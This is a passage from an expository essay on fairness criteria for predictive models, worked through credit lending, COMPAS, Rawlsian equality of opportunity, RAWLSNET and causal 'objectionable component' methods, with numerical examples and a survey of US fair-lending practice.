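Suppose also that a repaid loan earns the lender $18 and a default costs it $82, so the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. A lender that ignores group membership accepts only high scorers and earns $6,400. Among people who would repay, 75% of group 0 get a loan (540 out of 720), compared with 41% of group 1 (180 out of 440).

The lender could equalise these rates by also accepting middle scorers from group 1. That brings group 1 up to 75% (330 out of 440), but profit falls to $900. Or it could hold a lottery among the high scorers in group 0 and accept only 327 of the 600. Both rates are then 41% and profit is about $4,200. A lender maximising profit under the criterion would choose the lottery, even though group 0 loses 273 loans and group 1 gains none. Heidari and colleagues discuss the "leveling down" objection to such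 outcomes and mention that some egalitarians prefer a rule that allows a difference between groups when it makes the worse-off group better off. That rule would give the lender no reason to hold the lottery.

Real scores have many values, so a lender can compromise by raising the threshold a little for one group and lowering it for another. To find the cheapest compromise, Hardt and colleagues plot each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold (a "ROC curve"). Points at the same height on the curves have equal true positive rates, so the lender can try different heights and keep the most profitable one, which gives a threshold for each group.

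Equalized odds is harder, because all groups must be at the same point, and the curves may not meet anywhere useful. The lender may then need two thresholds for a group. It accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and draws lots in between. A lottery can only make a score less informative, so the lender ends up predicting every group as badly as the group it predicts worst. (The example above needs no lottery. Accepting middle scorers from group 1 happens to equalise the false positive rates too, at 21%.)

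These adjustments use a finished score, so nobody has to retrain the model. But the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had published in summary form. The scores run from 300 to 850. People counted as in default if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The data divide people into four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and Black.

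American lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and at that score 82% of people did not default. The study therefore assumes a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default.

| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of its members do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, 620 | 99.3% |
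| Equal true positive rates | One score per group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One score per group, so that the same share of all members qualifies | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this. For each group, the threshold that equalised true positive rates lay between the profit-maximising threshold and the one demographic parity required. The lender lost almost no profit by ignoring race, which also shows how little ignoring it changed.

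Requiring equal true positive rates cost the lender 7.2% of profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalized odds cost 19.8%, mainly because the scores predicted white borrowers' behaviour most accurately and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group, so some levelling down occurred with real scores too.

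The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it makes the differences between the rules clearer. The chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%. The study also treats whether each person defaults as fixed, although a loan's terms can affect repayment. Khan and colleagues (2021) describe a borrower with a poor record who gets a loan at a ruinous interest rate, defaults because of the rate and has a worse record next time.

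### Two histories with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues prove that different causal structures can produce identical statistics. They describe two imaginary worlds that no test based only on label, group and prediction can tell apart. Let A = +1 for members of a richer group and A = −1 for members of a poorer one, with half the population in each. Let Y = +1 for people who repay and Y = −1 for people who default.

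In what we can call the profiling world, the lender knows two things about each applicant. One is a fact that reveals the person's group, A, such as the language spoken at home. The other is a measure of financial conduct, X, which equals Y plus random noise (normally distributed with variance 1). 88% of the richer group and 12% of the poorer group repay, for reasons the lender doesn't observe. The most accurate score is the sum of the two pieces of information, R = A + X.

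In the wealth world, membership of a group affects how wealthy people are, and wealth alone determines their chance of repaying. The most accurate score is simply a person's wealth, so R is wealth. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that the statistics match, which they do in three steps:

1. The groups are the same size in both worlds.
2. Each group's scores have the same distribution. In the profiling world, repayers' scores centre on A + 1 and defaulters' scores on A − 1. In the wealth world, each group's wealth has exactly this mixture of two bell curves.
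3. The chance of repaying at each score is the same. In the profiling world, a person's group multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(2A) and their conduct multiplies them by e^(2X), so the odds are e^(2(A + X)), or e^(2R). In the wealth world, the odds are e^(2R) by design.

Together these three facts determine every statistic about label, group and score, so any test that uses only those statistics gives the same result in both worlds.

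Two people, one from each group, both score 0.5, and in either world each has a 73% chance of repaying. In the wealth world, they are equally wealthy and the lender treats them alike. In the profiling world, the person from the poorer group has a conduct rating of 1.5, which the lender lowers by 1 because of the person's origin. The person from the richer group has a rating of −0.5, which the lender raises by 1. Most people would object much more to the lender in the profiling world than to the one in the wealth world.

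The score R violates equalized odds in both worlds, while R − A satisfies it in both. In the profiling world, R − A measures conduct alone, which seems clearly fairer. In the wealth world, it measures wealth plus a bonus for the poorer group, a kind of affirmative action. Calibration reverses these results, since R satisfies it in both worlds and R − A violates it. More columns of data would not distinguish the two worlds unless somebody knew what the columns meant, because an analyst could fit either causal story to the same table.

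The result matters even more for substantive equality. Suppose we know we are in the wealth world. People might have inherited their wealth, or they might all have started with the same amount and some saved more. With suitable numbers, the statistics would again be identical. Under Rawls's principle, a society is unjust if equally talented and ambitious people have different prospects because of inheritance, but differences that come from what people chose to do with the same start can be acceptable. A lender could pass or fail the "equality of opportunity" test in either society. Hardt and colleagues accept that the test can't prove fairness or unfairness, and recommend it as a way to find problems that need a closer look.

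### Treating the label as what people are accountable for

Someone who already knew that the label recorded only talent and ambition would not have this difficulty. Heidari and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to connect equalized odds to Rawls. They divide what is known about a person into features the person is accountable for and features they are not, written z. Let d be the benefit a person should receive given what they are accountable for, and let b be the benefit the model gives them. The difference, u = b − d, is the person's undeserved gain or loss. A model satisfies their version of Rawls's principle if, for every d and any two backgrounds z and z′:

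F(u | z, d) = F(u | z′, d)

F is the share of such people who get u or less, as in the economists' formula. So people who deserve the same must face the same distribution of undeserved gains and losses, whatever their background.

Now suppose that the benefit is the loan (b = Ŷ) and that people deserve a loan exactly when they would repay it (d = Y). A refused applicant who would have repaid has u = −1, a defaulter who gets a loan has u = +1, and everyone else has u = 0. The equation then requires the same refusal rate for every background among people who would repay, and the same acceptance rate for every background among people who would default. Together, these requirements are equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues' "equal opportunity" includes only the first, so even on this account it is weaker than the Rawlsian principle its name resembles.

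The proof is correct, but its moral justification depends entirely on the choice of d. If everyone deserves the same benefit, the equation gives demographic parity instead. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels may reflect past injustice, and that nobody should use equalized odds on these grounds without first checking the assumption about what people deserve.

### What repayment records reflect

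Researchers can now test this assumption for credit. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 25, 60% of people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 15% of people whose parents were in the top fifth. The figures were 69% for Black people and 31% for white people. Most of the late payments were on credit cards, student loans, and household or medical bills. Mortgages and car loans accounted for a very small share, so worse loan terms probably don't explain the early gaps.

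Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth explain only part of the gaps in late payment by class and race. People with higher incomes do pay late less often, and a borrower with an inheritance or a secure job can get through a bad month when an equally careful borrower without either may miss a payment. But more than a decade of income data explained only about 40% of the class gap and 30% of the racial gap. Gaps remained among workers with steady wage growth who stayed at the same firm. Adding measures of wealth left the racial gap unchanged and did not close the class gap. Bakker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on late payment.

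The evidence on childhood makes it hard to accept that the rest is conduct, for which people are accountable. After controls for the income and wealth of both generations, people whose parents had the lowest credit scores were about 44 percentage points more likely to pay late than those whose parents had the highest. This could have several causes, so Bakker and colleagues also studied families that moved between counties. People who spent more of their childhood in places where more people repay were more likely to repay as adults, even at the same adult income. In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, Horwich (2026) explains that the method compares siblings who moved at different ages, and reports that growing up in Bergen County, New Jersey, rather than Baltimore raises the chance of a clean record by 10 percentage points. In another version of *Credit Access in the United States*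 (2025), Bakker and colleagues attribute around half of the differences between hometowns to childhood exposure.

So the assumption fails for repayment, though less because of inherited wealth and job security than one might expect. The data don't measure talent, and the finding of one half applies only to differences between hometowns, not to all differences. But the assumption requires that d not depend on background at all, and these studies show that repayment does. A bank can reasonably care about a habit of paying on time. If people acquire that habit from their parents and neighbours, it is also part of the starting position that Rawls wanted to neutralise.

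Bad luck in adulthood is a further problem. If two equally careful borrowers take the same risk and one falls ill and defaults, only that one counts as undeserving under the label. Heidari and colleagues note that drunk-driving law, by contrast, punishes drivers for the risk they create and not only for the accidents they cause. They use the example to defend a link between luck egalitarianism and equal predictive value (the same share of positive labels among people with the same prediction). The link holds if the prediction measures what people are accountable for. In credit, this argument has the same weakness, because risk also depends on childhood.

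### Disagreement over which ideal each criterion expresses

Khan and colleagues changed their own classification between 2021 and 2022.

| Criterion | Heidari and colleagues | Khan and colleagues, 2021 | Khan and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Formal | Formal | Formal |
| Calibration or equal predictive value | Luck egalitarian, if the prediction measures what people are accountable for | Not classified by name; a test should be equally valid for each group, which is formal | Formal |
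| Equalized odds | Rawls, if the label does | Rawls, if talent and motivation are equal across groups | Formal-plus |
| Demographic parity | Rawls, if everyone deserves the same | Rawls, on the same condition | Not Rawls |

The 2022 entry for equalized odds fits lending best. A lender that equalises error rates still judges applicants by repayment and only changes how its mistakes are distributed, so it runs the contest for loans without helping anyone prepare for it. The 2021 paper reaches a similar conclusion about loans, arguing that formal equality is the natural standard because a bank's main concern is whether applicants are creditworthy now.

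The change also affected how Khan and colleagues interpret the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. In 2021 they described it as a conflict between formal and substantive equality. They now classify both as criteria for fair contests and attribute the conflict to unfair life chances.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

As the university example showed, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied the same arithmetic to COMPAS, where a positive label is bad because it means that a defendant reoffends. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, m the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and f the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. Rearranging the formula from the university example,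 with 1 − m as the true positive rate, gives:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, f has to differ. Among the 6,150 Florida defendants in the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Suppose v is 60% and m is 35% for both groups. Then f is 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The real tool missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the difference.

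If a high-risk score added 24 months to a sentence, the 17-point difference would mean an average of about four extra months for Black defendants who would never have reoffended.

Using the whole score instead of a threshold doesn't avoid the problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They require strict calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 must have a positive label. They also require the average score of people with a positive label to be the same in both groups, and likewise for people with a negative label.

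A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Let y be the average score among people with a positive label and x the average among the rest. Then p = py + (1 − p)x. If y is less than 1, this rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The base rates can differ only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The result holds for human judges as well as for software.

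The lending example shows both sides of the conflict. Its scores are calibrated, but people who would repay score 0.81 on average in group 0 and 0.62 in group 1. When the lender accepts middle scorers from group 1 to equalise the error rates, 90% of its group 0 borrowers repay, compared with 73% in group 1.

Real credit scores are too generous to disadvantaged groups overall, yet they underrate the members of those groups who repay. Bakker and colleagues looked at people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650. Over the next four years, 61% of the Black borrowers and 47% of the white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind, so the scores were too generous to Black borrowers as a group. Yet among people who did not fall behind, Black borrowers' scores were on average 71 points lower. The same pattern held for people from poor families, whose scores were 76 points lower than those of people from rich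 families. Calibrating the scores more accurately would therefore widen the overall gap. Perfect prediction would end the errors, but partial improvements may lower a disadvantaged group's scores first.

Loi (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argues that no single example can settle which criterion to give up, because fairness may require calibration in one case and not in another. In lending, calibration also protects borrowers from loans they are unlikely to repay. Equal true positive rates matter more to people who would have repaid but were refused a loan.

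### Base rates and unequal life chances

Khan and colleagues connect the conflict with life chances by treating a group's base rate as a rough measure of its members' chances. They say that if women had the same employment prospects as men, we would expect employers to hire equal proportions of each.

Unequal life chances are a reasonable explanation of the conflict in American credit, but the theorems don't establish it. They use only the fact that base rates differ, which can happen for many reasons. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that men and women differ in their rates of reoffending far more than any two racial groups do. Few people would conclude that men as a group have had much worse life chances than women. Kleinberg and colleagues apply their theorem to diseases that are more common in one group, where the difference may be purely biological. A measured base rate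 may also be wrong, for example when it comes from arrest records.

Equal base rates don't guarantee fairness either. Suppose each of two ethnic groups has 500 people from rich families, 90% of whom repay, and 500 from poor families, 50% of whom repay. Both groups have a base rate of 70%, so a lender can satisfy all the criteria between the ethnic groups. Yet childhood poverty still makes people far less likely to repay, which would show up only if someone compared people by class.

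A difference in base rates is therefore a reason to investigate its causes. Bakker and colleagues have done much of this work for credit and conclude that the way to remove both kinds of bias is to reduce the differences in repayment. They suggest that policies to build good credit habits in childhood and early adulthood are promising, but this is advice for governments and schools rather than for whoever sets the lending threshold.

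### How American lenders test their models

American lenders have used statistical models for decades, and fair-lending law has required them to avoid discrimination for about fifty years. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about what lenders do in practice for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every regulated lender in the study had a fair-lending team, though methods varied widely.

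A typical review starts with the model's inputs. Staff remove race and other protected characteristics, look for variables that stand in for them, and check that the remaining variables have a plausible connection to creditworthiness. Some lenders keep lists of green, yellow and red variables. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, lenders then compare results across groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't collect applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.

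If the gap is large, many lenders look for a model that performs about as well with less disparity. Most remove one variable at a time and retrain. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Some lenders accept no loss of performance. Executives make the final decision and can reject the fairer model as too expensive.

Lenders usually combine blindness with a loose version of demographic parity, which they apply only as far as profit allows. This is unlike the method of Hardt and colleagues, which uses thresholds that differ by race. Such thresholds would mean using race to decide on individual applications, and most lenders believe the law forbids them to use it even when building a model. Many keep demographic data from their engineers. One interviewee described engineers who were told that their model had failed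 a fairness test and had to change it, but were not allowed to see the results.

Some lenders also use base rates as a defence. One compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the group's past rates, and treats the model as low-risk if it does not widen the difference between groups. Another interviewee said that Black applicants' higher rate of default can justify their lower scores. This may be an adequate answer under formal equality, provided the records are accurate, but under substantive equality the past difference itself needs explaining, and the lender has shown only that its model reproduces it.

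Black and colleagues found that lenders did this work mainly because they feared government examiners, and federal pressure has since weakened. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact (unjustified group disparities without intent to discriminate) in its examinations. The Bureau then issued a rule, effective 21 July 2026, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. According to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, lenders should keep testing because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still cover it.

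The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer loans designed for groups with particular social needs. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by a consumer-law organisation, says the rule practically ends such programmes at for-profit lenders and notes a lawsuit seeking to overturn the rule. These programmes came closer to the substantive ideal than adjusting thresholds can, because they could offer credit on terms meant to help people build a record.

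## A proposal to select by talent and ambition

Equalized odds would express Rawls's principle if the label recorded only talent and ambition. Repayment does not record only these, so a selector could change what the model predicts. A university, for example, could try to predict who has the most talent and the strongest will to use it, rather than who will get the best marks.

Khan and colleagues describe this idea in their 2021 paper, though they reject it. They attribute it to computer scientists who reinterpreted Rawls to mean that a contest should measure talent and motivation and ignore qualifications that reflect unequal opportunities to develop. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) likewise treats this as a rewriting of Rawls. The argument for it has four premises:

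1. Rawls's principle allows people's prospects to depend on their talent and ambition, but not on their social origin.
2. A model can estimate applicants' talent and ambition from strong proxies.
3. Neither the proxies nor the label carries the effects of social origin.
4. The selector decides on the estimate alone and treats people with equal estimates alike.

If all four are true, people with the same talent and ambition have the same chance of selection whatever their origin, and this one decision meets the substantive ideal.

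### Strong proxies and unbiased proxies

E stands for a person's talent and ambition, C for social origin, S for the model's estimate and D for the decision. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a bar again limits the comparison to people who are alike in whatever follows it.

- Unbiased: S ⊥ C | E. Among people with the same talent and ambition, the estimates have the same distribution for every social origin.
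- Strong: E ⊥ V | S, where V is any other fact the selector could learn about an applicant. Once the selector has the estimate, no further fact improves the guess about talent and ambition.

The conclusion follows from the first condition. If the selector uses only S, the chance of selection for someone with talent and ambition e and origin c is a sum over every possible estimate s:

P(D = 1 | e, c) = Σ P(D = 1 | s) × P(s | e, c)

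When the estimate is unbiased, the last term is the same for every c, so the whole sum is too.

This proof does not depend on strength. A model that gave everyone the same estimate would be unbiased, and the selector would have to hold a lottery among all the applicants. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out that hiring by lottery can satisfy demographic parity and still feel far from fair. The second condition rules out a constant estimate because many facts would improve it.

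Real estimates can only approximate strength, and they can be biased even when they are accurate overall. In the warrior society, suppose scouts watch all 1,000 youths and rate 450 of them "promising". The scouts partly mistake the polish that youths gain from training for talent. The army then fills its 200 posts by lottery from the promising youths.

| | Number | Rated promising | Chance of a post |
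|---|---|---|---|
| Talented warrior-born | 100 | 100 | 44% |
| Talented commoners, trained | 100 | 100 | 44% |
| Talented commoners, untrained | 300 | 225 | 33% |
| Untalented warrior-born | 100 | 25 | 11% |
| Untalented commoners | 400 | 0 | 0% |

The scouts are right about 900 of the 1,000 youths, but all their mistakes favour the warrior-born. They overrate some warrior-born youths and underrate some commoners. An audit that compared only accuracy would suggest that any bias favoured commoners, because the scouts are right about 91% of commoners and 88% of the warrior-born.

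If every proxy were free of the effects of origin, any estimate computed from them would be too, whatever label the model had learned from. The label matters when the proxies do carry those effects, because it determines how the model uses them. Suppose a test score equals a youth's talent plus 20 points for training, and the file shows who had training. A model that learned from a true record of talent would subtract the 20 points, while one that learned from performance in battle would leave them in, because training improves that performance. A label free of the effects of origin could therefore make up for proxies that are not, provided the file contains enough about each person's upbringing. A selector who deleted all such facts in order to be blind to origin would make the correction impossible.

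When E replaces the label, the condition for an unbiased estimate is equalized odds, and the condition for a strong one includes calibration across social origins. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues therefore applies too. If talent and ambition are more common in one group than another, only a perfect estimate can meet both conditions.

### Talented recruits without training

Suppose the scouts never make mistakes. The army then holds its lottery among exactly the 500 talented youths, and each has a 40% chance.

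| | Posts for warrior-born and commoners | Chance for a talented warrior-born youth | Chance for a talented commoner | Recruits fit to fight | Youths who receive extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test of fitness | 100 and 100 | 100% | 25% | 200 | 0 |
| Lottery among the talented | 40 and 160 | 40% | 40% | 80 | 0 |
| Lottery among the talented, then training | 40 and 160 | 40% | 40% | 200 | 120 |
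| Training for all, then a lottery among the fit | 40 and 160 | 40% | 40% | 200 | 600 |

The lottery selects 20% of each caste on average, so it produces demographic parity without a quota. Unlike the quota, it also gives trained and untrained commoners of equal talent the same chance. It distributes posts just as a society that trained everyone would.

But 120 of the 200 recruits have had no training and cannot fight. The army has also turned away 120 youths who can, which clearly breaches formal equality. And the result is fair only if winning a post counts as success. If success means becoming a warrior who can fight, a talented warrior-born youth has a 40% chance and a talented commoner has a 10% chance (40 out of 400). This is the same four-to-one ratio as under the perfect test of fitness.

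Khan and colleagues make a similar objection on behalf of employers, who need people who are qualified rather than people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. As a compromise, they propose that the employer set a minimum standard, hold a lottery among everyone who meets it, and train the winners. A law firm could draw lots among all certified paralegals, and a software company among everyone who completes a short coding task, with or without a degree. This works when the minimum is well below the standard of the best candidates and the firm can teach the remaining skills. It would change nothing in the warrior society if the minimum were fitness to fight, since exactly 200 youths meet it.

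The results in the third row of the table are better than those in the second because the army trains its untrained recruits after choosing them. It trains 120 people instead of the 600 that universal training would require. The post has in effect become a place at a military academy, and selection by talent makes most sense for such places. Khan and colleagues add that universities can better afford to select this way than employers can, because a university shares the cost of training with the student, while an employer pays all of it.

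### Adjusting college admissions to equalise later prospects

*RAWLSNET* (Liu, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea of intervening before people compete for jobs. The method starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. In the paper's main example, talent and family status affect test scores, test scores and status affect admission to a prestigious college, and college and status affect who gets a good job.

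The user sorts the variables into those that justify inequality (talent), those that do not (status) and the rest. The user then names the decision to adjust (here, admissions) and the position at stake (a good job). RAWLSNET calculates the admission rates at which getting a good job is independent of status among equally talented people.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the college admits 70% of talented applicants from rich families. Of those it admits, 80% later get good jobs, compared with 40% of those it rejects. A talented rich applicant therefore has a 68% chance of a good job (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%). For talented applicants from poor families, the figures are 70% with college and 20% without. If the college admits a share a of them, their chances are equal when

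70a + 20(1 − a) = 68

so a = 0.96, and the college must admit 96% of them. If only 60% of poor graduates found good jobs, even a place for every talented poor applicant would leave them at 60%, and the college could close the gap only by also admitting fewer talented rich applicants.

The real calculation is harder because the college sees test scores rather than talent. It must set one admission rate for poor applicants with high scores and another for those with low scores, so that together the two rates equalise job prospects at both levels of talent. These conditions are linear equations, which a computer solves easily. When no workable solution exists, RAWLSNET finds the policy that comes closest. In Liu and colleagues' example, with admissions capped at 50% of applicants, this policy narrowed the gap in job prospects but did not close it.

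In an invented example about political campaigns, 42% of good leaders from ordinary families won elections, against 74% of those from political families. After RAWLSNET redistributed campaign funding, the figures were 63% and 68%. Changing the funding decision alone could not make them equal, because that would have required seven of the eight funding probabilities to be above 100%.

Liu and colleagues intervene in admissions rather than hiring to avoid new breaches of formal equality. On their view, a college place is not one of the advantageous positions that must go to the best qualified. By the time employers choose, the poor applicants who went to college really are better qualified. But in the example, employers still favour graduates from rich families over other graduates, and the admissions policy only compensates for this without removing any unfairness in hiring.

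The method also requires knowing how talent relates to everything else in the network. Liu and colleagues suggest asking experts or inferring talent statistically as a hidden variable. In their two tests on datasets, they used proxies for talent, which show how easily premise 3 fails. For an artificial dataset about IBM employees, the proxy was level of education. A comparison of men and women with the same education does not detect any unfairness in who got that education.

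The other dataset covered students in India, and the proxy was their earliest available school test score. Liu and colleagues changed who received internships in order to equalise men's and women's chances of a good salary.

| School test score | Men, before | Women, before | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51% | 31% | 43% |
| High | 62% | 34% | 48% |

Sex no longer makes a difference among people with equal test scores, but it may still make one among people with equal talent, depending on what went into the scores. The IBM results also involved levelling down, since at four of the five levels of education the new promotion rate was lower than the previous rate for either sex. Among employees with doctorates, for example, it fell from 40% for men and 37% for women to 35% for both.

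RAWLSNET can also be used without identifying talented individuals. Liu and colleagues generate data on artificial people from the adjusted network and call the result "aspirational data". In these data, the fair relationship between talent, status and jobs holds by design. If a learning method trained on them still produces unfair results, biased data cannot be the whole explanation.

### Removing the objectionable causes

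A selector could also leave the history as it is and remove its unfair parts from the prediction. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, call an unfair causal link an "objectionable component" and all other links neutral. The unfair link might run to a hiring decision from a person's accent, height or marital status, as well as from race or sex.

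Earlier causal methods typically fit a model under the constraint that the unfair effects cancel out or disappear. In the linear example that Tang and colleagues use, group membership A affects the outcome Y directly and also through M, which in turn affects Y both directly and through L. Writing θ for the strength of each link, the unfair effect is

θ(A→Y) + θ(A→M) × [θ(M→Y) + θ(M→L) × θ(L→Y)]

One method sets the direct link from A to zero and makes the two routes from M cancel, so that the part in square brackets is also zero. Many combinations of weights achieve this. Tang and colleagues show that these combinations also change, by different amounts, the weight of another feature nobody had objected to. They call this "disguised procedural unfairness" and hold that it violates fair equality of opportunity, because something arbitrary now influences people's prospects.

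That conclusion seems too strong. If a constraint happened to lower the weight on talent, it would do so for everyone, and equally talented people could still have equal prospects. But the criticism identifies a real defect, since the selector would have changed how much talent counts without a reason.

Tang and colleagues instead fit the model without a constraint and intervene when it makes predictions. For each objectionable link, they replace the person's real value with a fixed "reference point", while the neutral links still receive the real values. Suppose a model scores applicants at 40 points, plus 10 for each unit of talent, plus 15 if their parents are rich. If the link from parents' wealth to the score is objectionable, the selector can treat everyone as rich and add 15 points to every score, or treat everyone as poor and add none. The selector could also delete the term from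 this simple model, but a neural network has no separate set of weights that represents the unfair part, so replacing the input is more practical there.

The choice of reference point can affect who is admitted. If everyone with at least 70 points passes, more applicants pass when all are treated as rich. But if the number of places is fixed and only the ranking counts, both reference points in this example admit the same people. Tang and colleagues choose the reference point that most benefits the least advantaged, following Rawls's "difference principle", which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible.

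In the warrior society, the objectionable influence is caste's effect on training. The army could use "trained" as the reference point for everyone and predict how fit each youth would be after training. If its records included talent, this would pick out exactly the 500 talented youths. Otherwise, the army would know only that half of all trained youths are fit, so it would predict a 50% chance for all 1,000. The method can remove a known unfair influence, but it can't identify the talented youths without data on talent.

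### Fair equality of chances

Tang and colleagues appeal to Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which the right result is whatever a fair procedure produces. *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) treats prediction as an imperfect procedure, like a criminal trial, which should convict all the guilty and only the guilty but sometimes fails. The second view suits the proposal better, because talent and ambition provide a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on how the selector decides.

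Loi and colleagues use three variables. J, the justifier, is whatever justifies unequal outcomes in the case at hand, such as need, effort or talent. G is a group that matters widely in social life, such as race or sex. U is the benefit or harm a person receives. A procedure meets fair equality of chances if, for every j and any two groups g and g′,

mean(U | J = j, G = g) = mean(U | J = j, G = g′)

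People who are equally deserving, in this broad sense, must receive the same average benefit in each group. Every mistake is unjust to the person who suffers it, but the procedure is unfair only if mistakes are more common in some such groups than in others. It is both unjust and unfair if innocent Black defendants are convicted more often than innocent white defendants, whereas a higher conviction rate among innocent people who happen to be born on odd dates is unjust but need not be unfair. A lottery always meets the principle's requirement, although it gives many people things they do not deserve. Loi and colleagues present their principle only as a necessary condition for fairness, because a fair procedure may have to meet others.

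The principle can support either side of the conflict between equalized odds and calibration. Suppose a city gives cash to children who would otherwise drop out of school. Dropping out is both the label and what justifies the payment, and the payment is both the decision and the benefit, so the principle amounts to equalized odds. For calibration, suppose a company advises amateur drivers whether they are safe enough to race, and the benefit is surviving. If the advice itself determines who has a claim to survive, because drivers advised not to race had fair warning, then people who get the same advice must face the same risk in every group, as calibration requires. Loi and colleagues concede that this moral view is unusual, and that the real world may never offer a label that meets the conditions for equalized odds.

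*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a similar justifier to measure how unfair a partial failure is. When the label is the justifier and a positive decision is worth the same in every group, the unfairness equals the gap in true positive rates multiplied by what that decision is worth to someone with a positive label. In the earlier lending example, 75% of group 0's repayers got loans, compared with 41% of group 1's. If a loan is worth $1,000 to a repayer, the gap costs repayers in group 1 an average of $340 each. For a job worth $50,000, the same gap would cost $17,000.

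Fair equality of chances requires the proposed selection by talent when J is talent and ambition, G is social origin and U is the position. But the principle compares group averages, so it shares a weakness with equal true positive rates. It can be satisfied between the two castes even if trained commoners are far more likely to get a post than equally talented commoners without training. The army would have to treat trained and untrained candidates as separate groups to detect this.

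### How talent is distributed across groups

Nobody can check directly whether an estimate is unbiased, because that would require knowing people's true talent and ambition. If one group gets lower estimates, the cause could be a biased proxy or a real difference. Researchers therefore often assume that talent and ambition have the same distribution in every group (E ⊥ C). An unbiased estimate must then also have the same distribution in every group. If the selector applies one threshold or lottery rule to everyone, the selections should satisfy demographic parity.

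Much of the technical literature uses demographic parity to represent Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, for reasons like those Buijsman (2023) gives in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*. He considers a causal test the natural match for Rawls but doubts that anyone has accurate enough causal models. He therefore recommends demographic parity, or a conditional version that compares people who are alike in some legitimate respect. As long as groups have unequal opportunities, he thinks enforcing parity may be the best way to make access to education and jobs more equal. He accepts that this makes decisions less accurate, and thinks selectors should look carefully at who is harmed as a result.

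Liu and colleagues call it "extremely plausible (and perhaps morally obligatory)" to assume that talent is independent of race, sex and similar features. For race and sex, the assumption is a sensible starting point, since unequal upbringing is a known cause of unequal qualifications. But the derivation of parity requires the assumption to be true, and a moral duty to presume equal talent is not evidence of it.

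The assumption that talent is equally distributed is harder to defend for classes. If talents are partly inherited and also raise earnings, children of high earners could have somewhat more talent on average. Rawls's principle would still apply, because it concerns people with equal talent, however common talent is in each class, but parity could not be used as a shortcut to it. The assumption must also cover ambition, and equal ambition is more doubtful when one group has had much less encouragement.

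Even if talent is equally common among commoners and the warrior-born, it may not be equally common among those who apply. Suppose 200 of the untalented commoners don't apply. Two-thirds of the remaining commoners are then talented (400 out of 600), compared with half of the warrior-born. A fair lottery among the talented would select 27% of the commoners who applied and 20% of the warrior-born, so insisting on equal selection rates would be unfair to commoners.

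Parity is also weak evidence that an estimate is unbiased, since the army's earlier quota achieved it with no information about talent at all.

### Objections to selecting by talent and ambition

Premise 2 fails if Fishkin is right that talent is inseparable from upbringing. Khan and colleagues give the example of a child with a gift for acrobatics who is born into a circus family. The child practises hard, the family notices and teaches the child more, and the child then practises harder. Upbringing and effort both explain the result, and no one could calculate how much each contributed.

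A defender can reply that selectors don't need a complete separation, only evidence that depends less on upbringing than present skill does. University entrance tests are one attempt to provide such evidence. The army could also train all 1,000 youths for a month and see who improves fastest, which would probably work better than any statistical correction of existing records. But well-fed youths may learn faster too, and training everyone for a month is already a small step towards equalising opportunities. To measure talent more accurately, the army would have to make the youths' opportunities more equal before selecting among them.

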